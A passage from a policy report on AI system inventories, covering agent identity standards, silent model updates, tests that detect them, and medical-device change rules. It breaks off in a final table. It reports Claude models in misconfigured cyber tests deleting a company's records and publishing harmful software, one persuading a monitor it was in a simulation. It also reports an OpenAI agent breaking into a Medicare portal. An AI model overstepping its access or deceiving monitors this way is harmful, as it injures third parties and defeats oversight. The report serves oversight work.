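Standards bodies have been working on the technical side since 2025, but the work is still at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a white paper on the subject in October 2025. In comments for NIST in March 2026, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between what people expect of systems for managing agents' identity and access and what organisations have put in place. The same month, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

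NIST has the most ambitious programme. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative includes security and identity among its research aims. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues that proposes a demonstration project using existing standards. These include OAuth, which lets a program get limited access to an account without receiving the password, and SPIFFE, a framework for giving running software an identity that other software can verify.

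Booth and colleagues ask what information is essential to an agent's identity, and whether that information should be fixed or last only for one task. If NIST chose a fixed set that included the agent's operator and permissions, an agency could copy part of it into an inventory entry. If the information lasted only for one task, the agency would have no lasting information to copy.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's announcement of a conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. But the demonstration was still only planned in mid-November, when NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" and a draft project description was still to come. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper used "AI".) NIST has published a summary of the comments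 and, in October, a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) also issued final guidelines on a related subject, the protection of access tokens, which are short codes that programs present in place of a password. Those guidelines apply to online systems in general.

PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that government agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity. One agency may therefore be unable to identify an agent that another has registered.

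NIST's project will also begin with agents inside an organisation, which has some control over them, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. That is a sensible place to start, but a public website has no control over who sends an agent to it. An identifier only helps with attribution and doesn't stop an agent from doing something its operator never authorised.

### Test models with an open connection

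Two cases from 2026 show how far a system's access can differ from what its operator intended. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) had disclosed three of them in July.

Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and told it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The seven runs involved four models and lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each. One model mistook a real company for the similarly named fictional target, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published harmful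 software that 15 outside systems installed.

An access record for these tests would presumably have stated "Open internet: none", as the instructions did. It would have been wrong even if everyone involved had filled it in honestly. A technician could have found the mistake by trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment, which is a good reason to test access records as well as write them.

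Anthropic concluded that the models were partly at fault because they discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. But it also believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so both the models' behaviour and the separate limits on their access failed as protections.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. It found the fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened, although the evidence was already in the logs. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found no further incidents of similar severity. A reliable list of which tests had a working internet connection would have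 made the search much smaller.

A model's statements about its situation are poor evidence of what it can access. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran a new monitoring system on the transcript, the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor too, and it missed the incident. Checking the network connection would not have relied on the model's reasoning.

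A correct record of a system's access doesn't prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. An inventory that correctly listed internet access would at least have shown the people in charge that this test needed closer monitoring than an offline one.

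### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an agent that OpenAI was using internally had the ordinary task of researching medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

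OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. The damage was therefore small, but the agent had read and written files on a server where it should have had access only to published figures.

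OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

This failure differs from the one in Anthropic's tests. The agent needed some internet access to do its research, so a record of "open internet: yes" would have been correct. It got further because of a weakness in somebody else's server. A permission record lists what an operator has granted, but a capable agent may find ways to exceed it, so for one with an open connection, the record shows only the minimum it can reach. NIST's specialists warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or use credentials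 that somebody has left unsecured.

### Whether an inventory would have listed them

Public inventories would almost certainly have omitted both companies' systems. The American, British, Dutch and Canadian lists cover AI that public bodies use, but these systems belonged to private developers that were testing or using them internally. The EU database will cover high-risk products, and the AI Agent Index excludes internal agents. California's law addresses developers' internal use of models, but through risk summaries and incident reports rather than a list of deployments.

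In the Australian case, Services Australia's published statement about the AI it uses could have been complete and accurate while another organisation's agent was on its server. Inventories list systems by the organisation that runs them, but the people at risk may depend on a different one.

If the agent's requests had carried an identifier, Services Australia might have been able to tell from its own logs whose agent it was, without waiting for OpenAI's email. The software around the agent would have to attach the identifier automatically, because an agent that would break into a portal might also omit it.

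### How much to publish

The strongest objection to an access record is that attackers would read it too. The Federal Register notice mentions research by NIST staff on agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow the attacker's instructions. If a public entry showed that the benefits office's agent reads claimants' letters and changes payments without limit, a fraudster would know that hiding an instruction in a letter might be worth trying. The names of the agent's accounts and tools would help the fraudster even more.

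One reply is to publish broad categories and give the details only to a regulator. For the benefits office, the division might look like this:

| Part | Public entry | Regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions and systems** | Reads case files and changes payments | Exact permissions on each system |
| **Credentials** | Has its own account | Account name, expiry date and who can cancel it |
| **Open internet** | No | The addresses it can contact |
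| **Spending limits** | Yes or no | The amounts |
| **Undoing actions** | Staff can reverse payment changes | How the backups and logs work |

Neither column needs to include the passwords or keys themselves. The arrangement wouldn't be new, because American agencies already send OMB a fuller inventory than the one they publish, and the EU's database will have a secure section for police and border systems.

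A fraudster would still learn something from the public column. But claimants and legislators have a strong interest in the same facts, and an office worried about publishing "Spending limits: no" can set a limit. Secrecy also offers less protection than it might seem to, since the agent in Australia found a way into the Medicare portal without using an inventory.

Outsiders couldn't check the regulator's half, so the regulator would have to compare a sample of the records with the real permissions. A single file describing what every government AI agent can reach would also be a very attractive target for attackers. It may be safer to leave the details with each agency and give inspectors the right to see them on request.

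## How often the system changes after it is listed

A record of a system's model, autonomy and access lasts only until the system changes, which can happen without any change to its name.

### What can change under one name

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, distinguish changes to the model itself, changes to the system around it, and differences between the places where people use it, such as a chatbot and a programming interface. The benefits office's chatbot could change in at least seven ways:

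| What changes | What might happen at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| **Weights** (the numbers a model learns in training) | The supplier trains the model further, and its summaries get shorter |
| **Numerical precision** | The supplier rounds the weights to save money, and the model gets more dates wrong |
| **System instructions** | A new line tells the model to leave out "irrelevant" medical details |
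| **Filters** | A stricter filter blocks files that mention self-harm |
| **Retrieval** | The search model passes on five pages from each file instead of ten |
| **Routing** | A cheaper model handles short files at busy times |
| **Tools** | The chatbot gains a link to the payment system |

An inventory field for the model's version might reveal the first of these changes, but probably none of the others.

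Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it affects how the system behaves and nobody has publicly tied it to a named version and date, even if the provider isn't hiding anything. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recount in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that altered instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak but went unnoticed for weeks, during which Anthropic could not have reported them.

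### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point at different versions. For example, "gpt-5" is an alias and "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is a snapshot.

A customer who uses an alias gets improvements and safety fixes automatically. A customer who uses a snapshot can test the next version before moving to it, but has to move eventually because providers retire old snapshots. Either choice can be sensible, but test results stay valid much longer with a snapshot.

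Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months behind DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat". DeepSeek published notes on them, so a customer who read the notes would have known about the changes. But an inventory entry that listed the model as "deepseek-chat" would have looked correct throughout.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall list "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an alias in one passage but report elsewhere that Anthropic's undated names have referred to fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation. An official filling in a form could easily make the same mistake, so the form should include a question about whether the name can be reassigned to another version.

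A snapshot also fixes only the model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 snapshot may answer a question on one service but not the other. The host can affect precision and retirement dates too. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days. An entry therefore needs to name the host as well as the snapshot.

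### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that develop models and sell access to them, and seven hosts, which run models for customers. They asked 29 questions about each developer, covering version names, changelogs, chatbots, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. They asked four other questions about each host.

The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Six of the hosts met three of their four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two.

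The answers to individual questions are more useful than the totals:

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Measured safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A changelog that covers changes in behaviour, not just launches | 3 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
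| A changelog that flags changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to tie the model being served to its evaluation | 0 |

(The paper's text gives four developers for changes in behaviour, but its score is three.)

Most developers test their models and publish results, but those results are hard to connect to a model in use. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can call "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it tested that snapshot.

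Anthropic is the only developer that specifies which snapshot of its model it evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall consider even this only a partial success. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released version. But some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest scores is a cautious way to estimate the worst case, but it means some scores don't describe the released model.

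The zero in the last row depends on a strict standard. Under the test in the paper's appendix, outsiders only need to be able to use public information to connect a served model to a published evaluation. Under the test in the main text, they must be able to verify that the served model is identical to the evaluated one, including the instructions and filters. Anthropic might pass the looser test. Almost no remote service could pass the stricter one today, because customers must rely on the provider to tell them which model produced an answer.

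The host Replicate comes closest to a technical solution. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a file fingerprint like those in AI bills of materials, and keeps old versions available. If the benefits office tested a model there in January and recorded the hash, it could call the same version in June. The office would still have to trust Replicate to run the files the hash refers to, but Replicate couldn't quietly point the same hash at different files, as a provider can with an alias. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their sample, and they take Replicate as proof that fixed identifiers are practical.

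One researcher did all the scoring. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies separately, so the study doesn't measure how closely two scorers would agree. The scorecard also covers only what outsiders can see, and Meta's low score may partly reflect a service that was behind a waiting list for part of the study.

The totals also include points for some less important practices. A developer can earn up to three points for giving long notice before retiring a model, but only one for naming the snapshot it evaluated. Cohere came second overall without naming its evaluated snapshot, and its terms forbid customers from benchmarking its models.

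### How long a yearly entry stays current

Some simple arithmetic shows what this means for a list that comes out once a year. Suppose changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r per month, and the office refreshes its entry every T months. The chance that nothing has changed t months after a refresh is e^(−rt). Averaging that chance over the whole period gives the share of time for which the entry is current:

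**Share of time current = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)**

Ten releases in nineteen months is about 0.53 a month. With a yearly refresh, rT is about 6.3 and the entry is current about 16% of the time, or 58 days a year. The chance that it is still current the day before the next refresh is about 0.2%.

The formula assumes that the entry is correct at each refresh, that changes come independently at a steady rate, that any change makes the entry out of date, and that the provider never returns to an earlier version. None of these assumptions is exactly true. If DeepSeek's releases had been evenly spaced, an entry refreshed at a random point between two of them would be current for only about 8% of the year. If the releases had come in bursts, the figure would be higher than 16%. If the first of the ten releases was the starting point rather than a change, there were only nine changes and the figure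 rises to about 18%.

Publication delays make things worse. If an office writes its entry two months before the list comes out, the 16% falls to under 6%.

"Current" here describes a field that names the version, or test results attached to the entry. A vague entry stays true much longer. "Uses a large language model" would have been true of "deepseek-chat" for all nineteen months, but readers couldn't have used it to tell whether January's test still applied. An office could also avoid most of the problem by using a snapshot, since r for the model would then be close to zero until the provider retired the snapshot.

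### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a hosted model, but they can send it the same prompt many times. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and picks one according to those probabilities, so its answers vary. The pattern of variation should stay roughly the same as long as the system does. A tester can compare today's pattern with last month's to look for a change, or with the pattern from a trusted copy of the model to check whether a different model has been substituted.

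In the cheapest version of this test, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the service reported for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the system, partly because each request shares a computer with other customers' requests. The researchers therefore compared the averages from one 24-hour period with those from the next.

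The researchers ran this method every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints (an endpoint is the address at which a provider serves one model). They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of extra training. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

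Nobody confirmed any of the 37 changes, but the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, although customers might expect them to be the most stable because anyone can download the original. The researchers found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints, where the average rate would have produced about six, so some providers seem to keep their models stable.

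The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, report probabilities. A later method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the answer. It searches for prompts on which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. When the model's randomness setting is at its minimum, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these prompts sometimes produce one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and then one of the tokens stops appearing.

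The researchers tried short prompts three times each and kept those that gave different answers. They then used them to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a changelog entry in which the host, Together AI, reported that it now sent requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

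Both studies give a rate of change that fits the formula:

| Source of the rate | Changes per year | Current with yearly refresh | With quarterly refresh | With monthly refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's release notes | 6.3 | 16% | 50% | 78% |
| 53 endpoints, 23 days | 2.4 | 38% | 75% | 91% |
| 189 endpoints, over four months | 0.9 | 67% | 90% | 97% |

DeepSeek therefore probably changes more often than is typical. The middle row is a rough estimate because it is based on eight changes, and because the researchers chose fairly cheap endpoints on which their method worked. The rates all exclude changes a seller makes to its own product after buying access to the model, so the benefits office's chatbot could change more often than any row shows.

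### Detecting a substitute model

Some sellers don't serve the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, describes one that charged the official price for GPT-5, but whose answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open-weight model.

A partial substitution, such as a provider sending one request in ten to a cheaper model, is harder to detect. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) test for this in *API-TAIL* by running their own copy of the advertised model and calculating how improbable each answer is under that model. An honest provider's settings, such as a penalty for repeating words, tend to make the whole batch of answers slightly more or less probable, while a substitute model produces a few outliers. The test adjusts for the general shift and then counts the outliers.

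With 200 requests, the test gave a false positive in at most 6.9% of trials for each of 26 endpoints with no substitution. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. Each audit cost under $0.16 in fees and needed a few minutes on a specialised chip.

The test did worst when the substitute was closely related to the model it replaced. In one of the 16 combinations, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and writing long answers. The test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. This is a serious weakness for detecting silent updates, because an ordinary update replaces one release with the next.

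The tester also has to decide which differences to ignore. One provider openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged that provider in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. This is a false alarm for someone checking only whether the model was swapped, but an assessor would want to know about the added instructions.

A test that tolerates more differences detects fewer substitutions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported that its method detected substitutions, including models with reduced precision, better than earlier methods did. When Mei and colleagues adapted that method to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings as their own, it caught none of the 10% substitutions. Because they were testing a rival method, an independent comparison would be useful. However, *Referential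 Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a separate 2025 study that also concluded that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

Several other things can defeat these tests:

- **Closed weights.** Substitution tests like these need a copy of the real model, which rules out Claude and GPT-5.
- **Hidden output.** The tied-token method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.
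- **Minimum lengths.** In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests more expensive.
- **Recognition.** A provider could spot the test prompts and answer them from the old model, although it would look very bad if anyone found out.
- **Contracts.** Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be used to prevent it.

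Even a successful test shows only that something changed, not whether the change was a new model or a new set of chips, or whether it matters to claimants. The benefits office could learn more by keeping 200 old files with correct summaries that staff have already checked, and running the files through the chatbot every month. This would be less sensitive than the tied-token method and take more staff time, but it would test the whole product, including the supplier's instructions and search model, and measure the errors the office cares about.

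### When a change must be reported

Testing from outside would matter less if providers had to report their changes. But a reporting rule would have to specify which changes count, so that providers don't have to issue a public notice every time they fix a typo in their instructions.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and it needs a new one after any "substantial modification." This means a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the law or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't require a new assessment.

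Outsiders, and often insiders, find it hard to judge whether a change "affects compliance". Suppose the supplier of the benefits office's agent tells it to be stricter about missing documents. The purpose and the model stay the same, but more claimants lose money. The supplier could argue that this affects compliance or that it doesn't. It could also make ten small changes, none of them substantial, that add up to a very different system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how to apply the term. The Commission has published a computing-power threshold for modified general-purpose models, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that it mainly concerns extra training. A new instruction or filter uses almost no computing power.

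The paperwork and expense of a new assessment can also discourage improvements. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that they often lead medical device makers to sell a version whose AI never changes, even though a fixed model can become less accurate as patients and equipment change.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What it might look like at the benefits office | What the provider must do |
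|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | A new model scores much higher on a standard test, or refuses far fewer harmful requests | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| **Drift** | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past an agreed limit | Update the documentation |
| **Component** | The supplier changes the instructions, a filter, the search model, the routing or a tool | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

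The component trigger is the most useful for an inventory. It would cover most of the changes that a version number misses. The provider would only have to notice that it had made a change, not judge whether the change was important. The stricter agent would go in the log. The log could become very long, so readers would need a way to filter it.

The other triggers depend on thresholds, for which the paper gives only illustrative numbers. A provider could also tune its system to stay within the limits on the official prompts while its behavior on other prompts changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some secret, but admit that this would only reduce the problem. Their proposal fits hosted models best, because once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can modify them and the developer may never find out.

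### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a third approach for medical AI, which is to agree on future changes in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the plan's three parts: the changes the manufacturer plans to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

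*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a type of lung scarring, updated it under such a plan. The retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data was not used to train it. The maker also had to show that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

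This is much clearer than "substantial modification", because both sides know before the change which tests it must pass. But it only works for changes that the manufacturer can predict, and it is still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices it examined from 2024 (16.7%).

Changes made under these plans do not appear on FDA's public list of AI medical devices. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed all 1,614 entries on the list as of October 2026. Each entry is one authorisation, so the list gains an entry when a manufacturer applies again for a new version, but not when it makes a change under a plan, which needs no new authorisation. The list would show the original Fibresolve and its date,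 but not the update.

The list also contains very little information about the AI. Its six fields are the date of the decision, the application number, the device's name, the company, the medical specialty of the panel that led the review, and a product code. None gives the model's type or version. A hospital could look up a device that reads chest scans without learning whether it contains a small image classifier or a large general-purpose model. About a quarter of the entries are for imaging systems, such as ultrasound machines and scanners, whose users may not realise they contain AI.

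On *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that hosts the list, FDA says the list isn't comprehensive because it finds devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms. FDA also says it "will explore" ways to tag devices that use foundation models, including large language models. The six fields that Alshahrani copied in October 2026 don't include such a tag.

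For now, anyone who wants to know the model type has to look elsewhere. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations to classify what the AI did, and found that none yet involved a large language model. Companies sometimes reveal more than the regulator does. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, by the consultancy Innolitics, gives the example of a tool from the company Aidoc that flags rib fractures. FDA cleared it in December 2024, and Aidoc later announced that the tool came from its own foundation model.

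FDA is considering how its rules should apply to generative AI, where many changes will come from somebody other than the device maker. Its discussion paper of August 2026 covers changes to models, instructions, retrieval and filters, including updates by an outside developer. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from having the manufacturer record a change internally to requiring FDA's permission before each change. FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper isn't binding, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

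The device maker would remain responsible for the finished product, so it would need to know when its supplier's model had changed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA asked about using contracts and technical controls for this. A contract seems the better starting point, because a closely related model can easily pass the outside tests.

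FDA also suggested that developers of foundation models could voluntarily give it a confidential file about each model, which device makers could then cite in their applications. FDA could see from these files which devices depend on the same model, but a hospital that had bought two of those devices couldn't use the files to learn that they share a model.

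## What the four fields would allow together, and what they would cost

Suppose a researcher finds that one version of a language model sometimes uses the wrong person's income when two people in a case file share a surname. A regulator wants to know which benefits offices to warn first. The sector's inventory lists 100 deployments and gives four facts about each: its model, what it can change, whether anyone approves its actions, and when it last changed.

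### Five deployments out of 100

| Question | Deployments left |
|---|---|
| Is it on the list? | 100 |
| Does it use this model family? | 70 |
| Does it run the faulty version? | 42 |
| Can it change records? | 12 |
| Does it change them without approval? | 5 |

If each of the last five takes 2,000 actions a day and the fault causes errors in 2% of them, together they make 200 wrong changes a day that no clerk has seen. The regulator can phone five offices in a morning and ask them to make their agents read-only until somebody fixes the model.

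The other 37 deployments with the faulty version produce another 1,480 errors a day if they are equally busy. Seven of them send their changes to a clerk and 30 can't change records at all, but the errors can still do harm because clerks will sometimes approve a wrong change or act on a wrong summary. The regulator should call these offices next.

With only names and purposes, the regulator would have to ask about all 100 systems. At ten calls a day, this would take two working weeks. The five agents would make about 1,100 wrong changes, on average, before the calls reached them. Pausing every system at once would be faster, but it could hold up 200,000 actions a day.

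Losing a single field does less damage. The figures below assume that write access and autonomy are each equally common across models, and that systems with write access are as likely as others to act alone.

| What the list leaves out | Deployments to call first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| Version, or date of last change | About 8 |
| Model family and version | About 12 |
| Autonomy | 12 |
| Access | About 18 |
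| All of these | 100 |

Access is the most valuable field here because fewer than a third of the deployments can change records. In a sector where nearly all of them could, the field would barely narrow the search. The date matters as much as the version because the regulator can't trust a version number without it. An office that listed a safe version in January may have moved to the faulty one since, and if a model changes often, an entry updated once a year may be current for only two months.

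### How blanks add up

American agencies complete about 55% of the form fields that Das and Guha compared. If each of the four fields in the regulator's search were filled in for 55% of records, and the blanks fell at random, only 0.55⁴ of the records, or about 9%, would have all four. A regulator who searched only those complete records would have a 62% chance of finding none of the five dangerous deployments.

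The regulator would do better to keep every deployment whose answers don't rule it out. Under the same assumptions as before, that gives a list of about 25, including all five dangerous ones. The regulator would have to make 20 extra calls because of the blanks.

In practice, blanks tend to cluster by agency. Das and colleagues found that two departments accounted for most of the changes on four questions between 2024 and 2025. If some offices answered all four questions and the rest answered none, each field could still be 55% complete, but 55% of records would have all four answers, rather than the 9% expected if blanks were independent. The blanks could also be spread so that no record had all four. A government should therefore publish the share of records with all four answers, because readers can't work it out from each field's completion rate.

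Clustering helps a regulator who looks only at complete records and hurts a more cautious one. If 45 of the 100 deployments have no answers, the cautious regulator has to call all 45, plus about three of the others. The complete records may also be a poor sample. If the offices that didn't answer were all hospitals, a search of the complete records for a fault in reading medical letters might find nothing.

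On the other hand, blanks are easier to fill when they are concentrated in a few agencies. For example, Veterans Affairs filled in most of its missing safeguard answers soon after a deadline. Five agencies account for 58.2% of the American entries, according to Das and Guha, so persuading a handful of departments would improve much of the inventory. In Public Sector Tech Watch, the European collection, the five largest of 1,415 organisations account for only 4.2% of entries.

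### Ten vendors, one main model

A regulator would also like to know how much a sector depends on one supplier before anything goes wrong. A common measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' shares:

**HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …**

It equals 1 if a single supplier has the whole market and approaches 0 if there are many small ones. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. Suppose ten vendors each supplied ten of the 100 deployments, but built their products on only three model families:

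| | Shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By vendor** | Ten of 10% | 0.10 | 10 |
| **By base model** | 70%, 20% and 10% | 0.54 | 1.9 |

A fault in the main model could affect 70 deployments, even though a count of vendors makes the sector look diverse. An office that switched vendors to avoid the fault might well get the same model again.

Concentration can also be higher by vendor than by base model. If one cloud company supplied all 100 deployments but split them equally among five model families, the HHI would be 1 by vendor and 0.2 by base model. A fault in one model would affect 20 deployments, but an outage at the cloud company could stop all of them. A regulator needs both figures, preferably weighted by the number of people affected, since one deployment may handle more cases than the other 99 together.

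Das and Guha calculated a version of this index for the organisations that file the records. Singapore's list was the most concentrated, because one university filed 46.7% of the entries. They used a normalised index, which is 0 whenever all shares are equal. That suits their purpose, but two suppliers with equal shares would get the same score as ten, so the ordinary index is better for measuring dependence.

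The American inventory has no field for base models, so nobody can calculate the more important figure from it. A security specialist quoted by VentureBeat recommended that companies with the same problem log which services call a model instead of keeping a list of vendors.

### Different models, same mistakes

Even the base-model figure may understate the problem, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but accurate models also tended to share errors with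 each other, even when different companies made them.

A Google model and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. This would give anyone compiling an inventory a good reason to ask whether the two share a base model, though it doesn't prove that they do.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview, and about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of that gap is legitimate, since 20 good judges working separately would tend to reject the same weak applicants.

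Those models are now old, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Pairs of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, even after the study adjusted for questions with an especially tempting wrong option.

They also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended questions, as in a zip file, because texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. The pairs that shared the most patterns scored 0.167 for shared errors, and those that shared the fewest scored 0.086, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help predict shared errors (0.141 against 0.139). The link with compression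 ran in the same direction on all ten benchmarks but was statistically clear on only four.

Consulting several models is less useful when they tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts.

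Voting can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, since models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Even without shared errors, the weaker models would probably have lowered the vote's accuracy somewhat.

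This matters to the benefits office if it uses one model to approve another's work. Suppose its agent makes 40 errors a day. A reviewing model that missed one in ten would let four through, but one that shared the agent's blind spots on half of them would let through at least 20. An inventory entry that lists "approval required" should therefore specify whether a person or a model approves.

Most of this evidence comes from test questions. A botched update to one model won't usually affect its rivals, so the regulator should start with version numbers when looking for that kind of fault. If most language models make the same mistake, the regulator should instead start with model class and call every office whose language model can change records.

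### A minimum record

The record below would be enough for the regulator's search. It covers one deployment.

| Field | Who knows the answer | How to check it | Who should see it |
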